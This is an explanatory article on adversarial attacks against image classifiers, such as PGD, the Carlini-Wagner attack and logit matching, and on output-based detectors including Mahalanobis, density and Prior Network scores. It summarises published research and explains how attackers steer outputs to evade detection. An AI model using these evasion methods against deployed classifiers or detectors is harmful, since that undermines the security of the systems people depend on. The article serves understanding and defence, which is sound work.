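# Adversarial attacks on neural network outputs and the limits of detecting them as outliers

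## What does it mean to attack a network's outputs rather than its inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers demonstrated such inputs against spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two teams independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call resistance to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

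Some defenders have tried to detect attacks by checking the network's outputs instead of its inputs. They assume that a change too small to see in a picture must still produce unusual numbers when the network processes it. An output-outlier detector therefore rejects an input when the resulting numbers are unlike those that normal inputs produce. How well this can work depends on how much control an attacker has over those numbers.

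### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of a truck from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 images in ten classes, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has three colour values, so a network receives the photograph as 3,072 numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked a CIFAR-10 network small enough to follow from end to end. Its first layers pick up local patterns, and two further layers of 256 values each then condense the result. Every layer works in much the same way. It takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each, and sets negative results to zero.

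The 256 values in the last of these hidden layers are the image's features. A final layer takes ten different weighted sums of the features, one for each class, and these ten raw scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose the photograph of the truck gets a logit of 9 for "truck", 6 for "automobile" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The softmax gives "truck" a probability of about 0.95 and "automobile" about 0.05, so the label is "truck".

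That last step loses some information. Adding 10 to all ten logits leaves every probability unchanged, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. And once one logit is much larger than the rest, its probability is so close to 1 that increasing the logit further makes no visible difference. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways. The network labelled all three versions "radio" with a confidence of 1, although their logits were vastly different. A detector that uses logits can therefore distinguish between outputs that look identical as probabilities.

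A network's output space is the set of all score vectors it could return. Logit vectors contain ten numbers of any size, while probability vectors contain ten non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers compute them

Let x be the original image, y its correct label and x′ the altered image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) sets two conditions for an adversarial example: the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is small, and the network gives x′ a label other than y. Researchers make "small" exact by fixing a perturbation budget ε and requiring that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, t, such as "ship" for the truck.

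Three distance measures are common. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. A typical limit is 8/255 in L∞, which lets every colour value move by up to eight steps on its scale from 0 to 255. If all 3,072 values in the truck's photograph move that far, the L2 distance is about 1.74, with each value rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Attackers can often succeed with smaller changes. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network for large photographs, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

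None of these measures matches human perception exactly, and they may not fit at all outside images. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) suggest limiting the number of altered words for spam. They also note that an attacker can add content to a malicious PDF file but cannot feasibly remove it.

Finding x′ is an optimisation problem. When engineers train a network, they measure its error on an image with a loss function L and calculate how each weight should change to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and calculates how each pixel should change to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), changes the image in one step, adding ε to every pixel value whose increase would raise the loss and subtracting ε from every value whose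 increase would lower it. One such step, too small to see, changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use for L∞ budgets, step k is:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input value, and α is the step size. If a value has moved more than ε from its original, the projection Π returns it to the nearest limit of the permitted range. The steps increase the loss, but the method is named for descent because this is the same as descending the loss's negative. A targeted attacker replaces y with the label t and steps to reduce the loss.

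The search usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from other points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions, which is the argument for treating PGD as a standard test. The conjecture is based on experiments, so rare, better solutions that gradients do not reach may still exist.

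PGD fixes the budget and makes the error as large as it can. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces the label t. In its L2 form it solves:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

where f(x′) = max{ (largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t) − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ }

and Z(x′) stands for the logits of the altered image. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second compares the target's logit with the best of the others, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the image keeps its old label; if it is too large, the image moves further than it needs to. The attack therefore tries a series of values for c and homes in on one that works.

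The parameter κ (kappa) is a confidence margin. At the start, the truck's photograph has a logit of 9 for "truck" and 0 for "ship", so f is 9 and the search works to raise "ship" and lower "truck". With κ = 0, it stops doing so as soon as "ship" draws level, so the final image is only just misclassified. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that such examples are fragile because any slight further disturbance may restore the old label. With κ = 5, the search continues until "ship" leads by 5. Because the softmax depends on differences between logits, a lead of κ makes the target exp(κ) times as probable as the runner-up, or about 148 times for κ = 5. Setting κ therefore lets an attacker choose roughly where in output space the altered image will land.

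The attack worked much better when f used logits rather than probabilities. Carlini and Wagner tested the same difference with each on 1,000 cases from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with target labels picked at random. The logit version succeeded every time, while the probability version succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within their valid range. Carlini and Wagner attributed the failures to the gradient of the probability, which is tiny near the original image and grows steeply toward the adversarial one, so no single value of c works throughout. These experiments are a decade old and used small networks, but NIST still lists PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack among notable attacks.

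### Steering an output and tampering with it

Both attacks alter pixels, but in both the attacker's goal is a condition on the output. Nothing obliges an attacker to keep the usual condition, that the wrong class should win. The goal can just as well be one particular output vector v:

minimise ‖Z(x′) − v‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

An attack that "acts on outputs" is usually one in which the attacker can change only the input, and chooses the change to produce a particular output. "Steering" is a fair name for this. If the target output v is the logit vector of a normal photograph of a ship, the attack is called logit matching. A feature adversary matches the values of a hidden layer instead. Tramèr and colleagues found feature adversaries effective against many defences that try to detect attacks.

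The attacker can steer the output only to vectors that some permitted image produces. If the vector v is not one of them, the search finds a nearby vector instead.

The idea of blending in with normal data is older than its use on outputs. Biggio and colleagues added a term to their attack that pulled the altered sample towards regions of the classifier's input space where legitimate samples are common. They called this "mimicry", after a technique for evading network intrusion detectors. With this term, the sample might need more changes to reach the same score from the classifier. A steering attack instead imitates normal data in the network's outputs.

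Attacking outputs can also mean tampering, where the attacker replaces the output itself. This requires a different kind of access, such as a place in a federated inference system, where several parties run their own models on the same query and a server combines the answers. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) assumes that fewer than half of the parties may return any probability vectors they like. A dishonest party's vector only needs non-negative entries that add up to 1, and the party doesn't have to disguise an image or stay within a budget ε.

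Standard descriptions of attacks on classifiers mostly concern steering. Rando and colleagues write that an adversarial-example attacker "has exactly one ability", to modify the input. NIST lists six capabilities for attackers of predictive models: control of the training data, the model, the test data, the labels and the source code, and the ability to send queries. Control of the test data covers steering, but the list has no separate capability for replacing a model's finished output.

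The section "What if the attacker can alter the outputs directly?" covers tampering. The sections before it, and the later ones on theory, what evasion requires, and testing, deal mainly with attackers who can change only the input.

### Detectors, and what the attacker knows about them

A plain classifier labels every image, but adding a detector lets the system reject some. An output-outlier detector scores how unusual the logits, probabilities or late features are, and rejects the image if the score passes a threshold. An attack on the whole system must therefore make the classifier assign a wrong label while the detector still accepts the image.

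A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags. Neither rate alone shows how good the detector is, because a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Lowering the detection threshold raises both rates.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt a detector that reads values from inside a CIFAR-10 network. It caught 99% of the attacks that simple methods produced. Against their own stronger attack, the best version they managed to train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. If 100 out of 10,000 images were attacks, that detector would catch 81 of them but also flag 2,772 normal images, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real.

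The attacker in that test did not know that a detector was there. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker computes adversarial examples against the bare classifier, unaware of the detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows which detection scheme is in use and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
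- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters, and can search for an image that fools the classifier and the detector together.

The scheme in the 2017 paper comes from Biggio and colleagues, who described only limited and perfect knowledge of the classifier. The 2017 paper's levels instead describe what the attacker knows about the detector. Even its zero-knowledge attacker may know everything about the classifier, so its levels do not exactly match the now common labels of white-box, gray-box and black-box. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when the attacker has little or none, and gray-box in between. It counts adaptive attacks, which take account of the particular defence, as white-box.

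Researchers have disagreed about whether a defence should have to face an attacker who knows it so well. Ozbulak and colleagues called it "an unfair challenge to the defender" and argued that a simple check on the logits already catches many attacks. The usual answer is that the test is meant to find the worst case. A detector that works only while nobody knows about it gives little assurance once somebody does. NIST now says that defences need to be tested against strong adaptive attacks.

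In practice, an attacker with limited knowledge of the detector can do almost as well as one with perfect knowledge. The attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data, attacks the substitute with full access to it, and tries the resulting images on the real one. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models, and a larger κ makes transfer more likely. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with the kind of detector that had reached 81% on CIFAR-10, and 84% of their low-confidence examples transferred from one trained copy to another. High-confidence examples raised the figure to 98% but required 28% more distortion.

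## Why are adversarial inputs expected to produce unusual outputs?

An attack has to change the output to change a label. Output-outlier detectors rely on two stronger claims, that the output changes a lot even though the image barely does, and that it ends up where the outputs for normal images seldom fall. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) starts from the first claim, describing adversarial perturbations as tiny but "sufficient to induce large changes in the model output". *USAD* (2026), a detector, builds on the second, observing that adversarial examples typically lie slightly outside the region of feature space that normal images occupy.

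There is strong evidence that adversarial inputs change a network's outputs a lot. Whether the changed outputs are unusual is much less certain and depends heavily on the attack.

### Many small changes add up

The simplest argument for a large change comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and uses a linear model. Suppose that a score is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in the truck's photograph. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε gets the largest increase by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative one. Each value then contributes ε times the size of its weight, so the score rises by:

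ε · m · n

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight.

If every weight has size m = 0.02 and ε is 8/255, changing one pixel value can move the score by about 0.0006. If the changes to all n = 3,072 values push the score in the same direction, they move it by about 1.93. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, so the average effect is zero and its typical size is ε · m · √n, or about 0.035. The aligned change is therefore √3072 ≈ 55 times as large as the random one, even though each pixel value changes by the same amount. This is why a model can tolerate random noise and still fail against an attack of the same size.

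The gap between the effects of aligned changes and random noise grows with image size. A 64-by-64-pixel photograph has 12,288 values, which raises the ratio to about 111. Even if the weights were halved to keep the effect of random noise the same, an aligned change would move the score by about 3.9 instead of 1.93.

Recent measurements fit this pattern. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels across, and trained separate classifiers for each size. They then looked for the smallest distortion that would fool a classifier on 90% of the images. For a classifier that used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, the typical change per pixel value on photographs of vegetable seeds fell from about a third of a step on the 0–255 scale at the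 smallest size to about a tenth of a step at the largest. But this classifier resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the number of values entering the network was always the same. Other architectures also became easier to attack as the images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of large inputs or the design of the networks is responsible.

Neural networks are not linear, but many of their parts are nearly linear. For example, some parts set negative values to zero and leave positive values unchanged. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that engineers favour such parts because they make training easier, and that this leaves networks open to attacks designed for linear models. The fast gradient sign method is the best possible L∞ attack on a two-class linear model, and it also worked on the networks in that paper. It made a convolutional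 network mislabel 87% of a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with an average confidence of about 97% in the wrong labels.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights, with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension grows. The proof does not cover trained networks, whose weights are far from random.

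*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that a layer represents more patterns than it has values, so the patterns must overlap. Activating one pattern would then slightly activate others. These stray activations are small on normal images, but an attacker can alter an image so that many of them add up. The resulting errors feed into the next layer, where the same thing can happen again, so errors can grow with depth. In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of overlap, and models with more of it were generally more vulnerable. They could not control overlap in a full-sized network, so the experiments do not show how much of the vulnerability it explains there.

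*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) traced how an attack spread through the layers of vision transformers, another common type of image network. The attack affected a small share of neurons in layers 0 to 2, then spread in layers 3 to 8, reaching 30–40% of neurons by the paper's broader counts. The share fell markedly in the last one or two layers.

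### How an attack moves the features

Roth and colleagues measured the amplification on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. They attacked each photograph with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, and found that the PGD perturbation moved the features much further than random perturbations of about the same length.

They also measured how much of that movement affected the label. If φ(x) stands for the features of image x, and w_y for the weights that produce the logit of class y, the lead of "ship" over "truck" is:

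(w_ship − w_truck) · φ(x)

Only movement along the difference vector w_ship − w_truck changes this lead. PGD moved the features much further along the relevant difference vector than random noise did, even though Roth and colleagues favoured the noise by crediting each random direction with its best match among all the difference vectors. The movement also grew at a nearly constant rate as they went further in the PGD direction, as the linear argument predicts.

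They then asked what an attacker would do with direct control of the features. Their answer is that the best change has the form:

Δφ = α (w_ship − w_truck), with α ≥ 0

The proof splits any change to the features into a part along the difference vector and a part at right angles to it. The second part adds nothing to the lead, so the attack works just as well without it. The result assumes that the attacker is always allowed to remove the second part, which is true under a limit on straight-line distance.

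The truck's photograph starts with a logit of 9 for "truck" and 0 for "ship". If the difference vector has a length of 1.5, moving the features a distance of 6 along it makes the logits equal, because 1.5 × 6 = 9. If the attacker also moved the features a distance of 8 at right angles to this vector, the total distance would be 10, but the logits would still be equal.

That sideways movement doesn't help an attacker who wants to change the features as little as possible. But the limit is usually on changes to the pixels, not the features. An attacker can therefore use sideways movement to make the features look more like those of a real ship, as far as the pixel limit allows. The proposition identifies the most direct attack, and a detector designed to catch only direct attacks may miss the others.

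Standard attacks do tend to take the direct route. Let J be the table of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. When the network is confident that the image is a truck, the gradient for a targeted attack on "ship" points along:

Jᵀ (w_ship − w_truck)

This step is the direct feature change translated back into pixels. Roth and colleagues prove that a small enough step brings the features closer to the attacker's goal if it moves them at least partly in the right direction. They do not prove that an attacker can reach the goal by changing pixels, since that depends on the network.

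Signs of the direct route also appear in the network's outputs for nearby images. Roth and colleagues started from an adversarial image and added random changes at right angles to the attack. On average, these changes made the original class more probable. Their plots showed the adversarial image inside a narrow region, which they call the adversarial cone, with the original class on either side. They detect attacks by testing for the shift back towards the original class. However, adding noise generally did not make the original class probable enough to restore the correct label.

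The shift may occur partly because the adversarial image is still so close to the original. For PGD with a budget of 8/255, the adversarial image was only about 0.075 times as far from the original as from the nearest other image in the dataset. But Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, produced adversarial examples that had no cone and were nearly as stable under noise as normal images.

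### A large change can end somewhere ordinary

All these measurements compare an attacked image with its original. A detector receives a single image without the original, so it has to test whether that image's output resembles the outputs of normal images.

Suppose that an attack changes the truck's logits from 9 for "truck", 6 for "automobile" and 0 for everything else to 9 for "ship" and 0 for everything else. This moves the logit vector a distance of about 14, but the new vector is not unusual if photographs of ships commonly produce it. A much smaller move, of about 6.7, could give "truck", "automobile" and "ship" a logit of 6 each. Few normal photographs are likely to produce this three-way tie, so the smaller change would be easier to detect.

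There is good reason to expect a successful attack to produce an output close to normal ones. Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, reason that an adversarial image must resemble its original class in the first layers, because its pixels have hardly changed, and another class in the last layers, because its predicted label has changed. If so, the final output may be typical of the wrong class, and only the change in resemblance between layers would be unusual. They therefore built a detector that compares layers instead of relying on the last one.

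Carlini and Wagner tested the outlier assumption on the network's features, using a density score that another team had proposed for detecting attacks. The score is high when an image's features are close to those of training images with the label the network assigned, and a low score is supposed to reveal an attack. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they found the closest adversarial example they could and compared the two scores. The adversarial example had the higher score in 80% of cases, even though the attack did not try to raise it. By this measure, the adversarial example was usually more typical of its false class than the original image was of its true class.

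The same score did detect attacks on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Carlini and Wagner suggest it worked there because it behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier applied to the network's features. They also consider it essentially identical to another kind of classifier that earlier researchers had used to defend MNIST effectively. Success on a simple dataset is therefore weak evidence that the score would work on more varied images.

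An adversarial image might still be detectable if it lies unusually close to a decision boundary, where the label changes. Roth and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest boundary. The average L2 distance was 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for adversarial ones, so the natural images were slightly closer. On the straight line from an original to its adversarial version, the logits of the two classes crossed 43% of the way along on average, so PGD had gone well past the point where the label changed.

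That result applies only to attacks that use their whole perturbation budget to maximize the error. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 produces images that lie almost on the decision boundary. A defender who looks for borderline outputs may catch those images and miss the ones that PGD produces.

Where a detector takes its measurements matters as well. Gorton and Lewis counted how many patterns were active at different depths of ResNet18, an image classifier, using 100,000 images of each kind:

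| Part of the network | Normal images | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Last stage | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD nearly tripled the number of active patterns, while the one-step attack hardly changed it. In the first layer, the one-step attack stood out more than PGD. These averages do not show how many of the one-step images fooled the network, so failed attacks may account for part of the difference. Even so, a detector that counted active patterns in the last stage would work far better against PGD than against the older, weaker one-step attack.

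### Newer measurements on CLIP

The CIFAR-10 results are from 2017 and 2019 and concern small networks. Two newer studies examined CLIP, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding and picks the class whose text description has the most similar embedding. Both support the idea that ordinary attacks leave a measurable, though not simple, trace.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added random noise to normal and adversarial images and measured how far each embedding moved, relative to its length. With weak noise, the adversarial embeddings moved less than the normal ones, which the researchers call "false stability". They attribute this to PGD moving an image to a point where the embedding is very sensitive to changes in one direction, which random noise rarely follows. With stronger noise, the adversarial embeddings moved disproportionately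 far.

This and the adversarial cone, in which noise partly undoes an attack, can both hold. Xing and colleagues measured how far the output moved, while Roth and colleagues measured whether it moved towards the original class. An output can move only a little and still move mostly towards that class.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found the same reversal in a larger version of CLIP, across eight datasets and several kinds of noise. They also compared the adversarial embeddings with those of normal images in general, which is much closer to the comparison a detector has to make. The adversarial embeddings were clear outliers, further from the normal ones than any other group tested. Strong noise moved them back towards the region that noisy normal images occupy. Malik and colleagues infer that the attack had pushed the embeddings into small, isolated pockets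 of the embedding space.

This does not contradict the 80% figure from CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label, and compared the result with images of that class. Malik and colleagues mostly used 100 steps of PGD, which increased the error as far as a budget of 4/255 allowed. That attack does not stop when it reaches the outputs of another class, so it may well carry the embedding past them.

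The signal was imperfect even against this attack. About 10% of normal images also exceeded the threshold that Malik and colleagues chose for movement under strong noise. The test failed on two versions of CLIP that had been trained on adversarial examples, because normal and adversarial images moved by similar amounts. The attackers in these experiments did not know about the test and did not try to keep their outputs within the normal range.

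## How do detectors look for unusual outputs?

An output-outlier detector reduces the network's response to an image to a single score. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) shows that several designs follow the same procedure. The detector computes statistics that grow as the output departs from normal outputs, rescales them because the normal range differs between classes and layers, and combines them into the score, which it compares with a threshold. A defender who can accept a false positive rate of 1% scores 1,000 normal images and sets the threshold so that only ten exceed it.

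To pass, an attacker must keep the detector's score within its normal range but can change anything else about the output, so the properties a detector ignores matter as much as those it measures. Most of the designs below date from 2016 to 2019, and researchers have since defeated several of them using methods covered in "What happens when the attacker copies a normal output?" and "How does an attacker fool the classifier and the detector together?" Unless the text mentions a defence-aware or adaptive attack, the attackers here did not try to evade the detector.

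### Scores based on the probabilities

The simplest score is the largest probability, known as the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

The detector rejects an image if s(x) is too low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses this score to find ordinary mistakes and inputs unlike the training data. It also warns that the probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence. The score can still be useful if wrong answers usually get lower probabilities than right ones.

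An attack can easily break that pattern. If a Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 5 succeeds on a ten-class network, each of the other nine logits is at least 5 below the target's, so the target's probability is at least 1 / (1 + 9e⁻⁵), or about 0.94. The score measures only how confident the network is, not which class wins, how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, or where the features lie.

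A stricter check uses the whole probability vector. The defender averages the probabilities of normal images that received the same label, which gives a mean vector m, and measures how far the new vector p diverges from it:

D(p ‖ m) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ)

Suppose that images labelled "truck" have an average probability of 0.90 for "truck", 0.06 for "automobile" and 0.005 for each of the other eight classes. An image with these probabilities has a divergence of 0 from the average. If "frog" and "automobile" swap values, the divergence rises to about 0.14, although the largest probability is still 0.90. An image with a probability of 1 for "truck" has a divergence of about 0.11, so too much confidence also counts as unusual.

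This score tests whether the probabilities follow the usual pattern for the label. It ignores the features and the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the probabilities. It also gives the attacker an obvious target, since the vector m gets the best possible score.

### Comparing features with those of training images

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, looked at the last hidden layer instead. They assumed that adversarial images lie outside the region that real images occupy, and that this is easier to see in the features than in the pixels. Their density score compares an image's features φ(x) with those of every training image in the class t that the network assigned:

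K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over the training images xᵢ of class t

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at a distance of 1 contributes 0.37, and one at a distance of 3 contributes 0.0001. Too small a bandwidth leaves gaps between the training images, while too large a bandwidth blurs the edge of the class.

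The score measures whether the features are close to those of any training images with the assigned label. It doesn't use features from earlier layers. Feinman and colleagues saw why this might not be enough when they followed an attack on several handwritten digits. At each step, the density for the original class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. They expected the attack to move towards the wrong class without quite reaching it, and acknowledged that density might fail if the attack got very close.

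They therefore added a second score based on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen values in the hidden layers. Leaving dropout on after training makes the network give slightly different answers each time. Feinman and colleagues ran each image 50 times and measured how much the probability vectors p₁, …, p₅₀ varied:

U(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖pₖ‖² − ‖(1/50) Σ pₖ‖²

If all 50 runs give "ship" a probability of 1, U is 0. If only half do and the other half give "truck" a probability of 1, U is 0.5. But if every run gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5, U is 0 again. The score measures how stable the output is when parts of the network are missing, whatever that output is.

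The two scores worked best on different attacks. Feinman and colleagues used two versions of the basic iterative method, a forerunner of PGD that starts from the original image. On CIFAR-10, when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 83% of cases and density was lower in 76%. When the attack continued well past that point, uncertainty was higher in only 4% of cases, but density was lower in 99%. The extra steps made the network's answer more stable while moving the features further from normal ones.

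Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with a simple classifier and reported its performance as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless image. Guessing gives 50%. Across all their attacks, the AUC was 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The harmless images included some with random noise.

Carlini and Wagner used this same density score on CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial images usually had a higher density than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Feinman and colleagues had also used a Carlini-Wagner attack, and saw density fall in 92% of cases. But they used the version that limits the number of changed pixels, and its changes had an average L2 length of 2.70, while Carlini and Wagner kept their changes as small as they could. The difference in attacks may explain much of the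 disagreement, and it suggests that the density score depends on the attack making larger changes than necessary.

### Distance from the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the individual training images with a summary of each class. They computed the mean μ_c of the features in each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around their class means. The score is:

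M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

One detection score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, so a very negative value is suspicious. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 from the class mean adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first feature and 25 for the second.

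Lee and colleagues justified the score by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Under that assumption, the log-odds between two classes are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, as in a softmax classifier. Other distributions also lead to a softmax classifier, so using one does not show that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues therefore checked the assumption by assigning each image to the nearest class mean, and found that this was about as accurate as the softmax. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes this result as support for the assumption. The support is only partial, because nearest-mean classification can work well whenever the classes are far apart, whatever their shape.

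The full detector first changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises M, which Lee and colleagues found helps to separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. It also computes M at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with weights that a small classifier learns from examples. Both additions helped when they tested a CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. At a false positive rate of 5%, maximum softmax probability caught 32% of the photographs, M on the last features caught 55%, and the full detector caught 96%.

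On the same network, the full detector had an AUC of 99.9% against the fast gradient sign method and 95.8% against the Carlini-Wagner attack. For each result, Lee and colleagues learned the detector's weights from examples of the attack being tested. When they learned the weights only from the fast gradient sign method, the AUC fell only slightly for the Carlini-Wagner attack, to 93.9%, but dropped from 91.6% to 78.1% for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest way across a decision boundary.

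The same experiments show that a detector trained on one attack can fail badly on another. For comparison, Lee and colleagues tested a detector that combined Feinman's density score with maximum softmax probability. After training on the fast gradient sign method, it had an AUC of only 16% against the basic iterative method, meaning that it usually scored attacks as more normal than normal images. A likely reason is that the basic iterative method produces very confident outputs, which the detector had learned to associate with normal images.

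The Mahalanobis score tests whether an input's features are a normal distance from the nearest class mean, regardless of their direction from it. The score uses the nearest mean whatever label the network assigned, so it does not check whether that mean belongs to the assigned class. Including more layers in the score constrains an attacker further, because the distances must then be normal at several depths.

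### Training the network to signal an attack

A defender can let the network learn a statistic instead of choosing one in advance. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network, attacked its training images, and assigned all the resulting adversarial examples to an extra class. They then trained a new network on batches that were two-thirds normal images and one-third adversarial ones. On MNIST, this network has eleven logits, and it flags an input as adversarial when the eleventh is the largest.

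Grosse and colleagues computed fresh attacks on the new network. The network flagged more than 99.7% of fast gradient sign attacks with an ε of 0.2 or more, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. It flagged 84% of examples from the saliency map attack, which changes a small number of influential pixels. It also flagged about 0.5% of normal images, and accuracy on normal images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

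The results depended on the attacks used in training. A network trained only on saliency map attacks flagged 97% of fast gradient sign attacks at an ε of 0.275. A network trained only on fast gradient sign attacks flagged less than 10% of saliency map attacks, and 90% fooled it. On a collection of Android apps, the extra class seldom caught attacks, but it forced the attacker to change an average of 5.8 features of an app instead of 2.3.

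The extra class tests whether an input resembles the adversarial examples in the training set, so normal outputs have no fixed property that an attacker must imitate. The attacker only has to keep the eleventh logit below the wrong class's logit. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that optimisation-based attacks had since defeated the approach, although they required more computation.

Malinin and Gales, in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), trained a network to become less certain under attack instead. Instead of a single probability vector, a Prior Network returns a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible probability vector is. It has one positive parameter per class, computed from the logits z:

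α_c = exp(z_c), α₀ = Σ α_c, p_c = α_c / α₀

The probabilities p equal the softmax output. The total α₀ adds a measure of how tightly the distribution concentrates around p. Adding 10 to every logit leaves p unchanged but multiplies α₀ by about 22,000, which represents far more certainty about p.

The detector's score is the mutual information between the label and the probability vector π that the Dirichlet distribution describes:

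MI = H(p) − E[H(π)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability vector is spread, and E is the average over the Dirichlet distribution. With two classes and α = (1, 1), every probability vector is equally plausible and the score is 0.19. With α = (100, 100), p is still (0.5, 0.5), but the score is only 0.0025. The second distribution is concentrated near even probabilities, which indicates an ambiguous image, while the first gives no indication of what the probabilities should be.

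Malinin and Gales set a target distribution for every training image. For example, the target for a normal image might be 101 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, while the target for an adversarial image is 2 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. In a ten-class network, these targets give the correct class a probability of 0.92 for the normal image and 0.18 for the adversarial one, and it is the most likely class in both cases. The network therefore learns both to classify adversarial images correctly and to report high uncertainty about them.

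The training loss measures the divergence from the network's distribution to the target. An earlier version used the opposite direction, which made the network spread its distribution too widely when an image could belong to several classes. On CIFAR-10 without attacks, reversing the direction cut the error rate from 14.7% to 7.5%.

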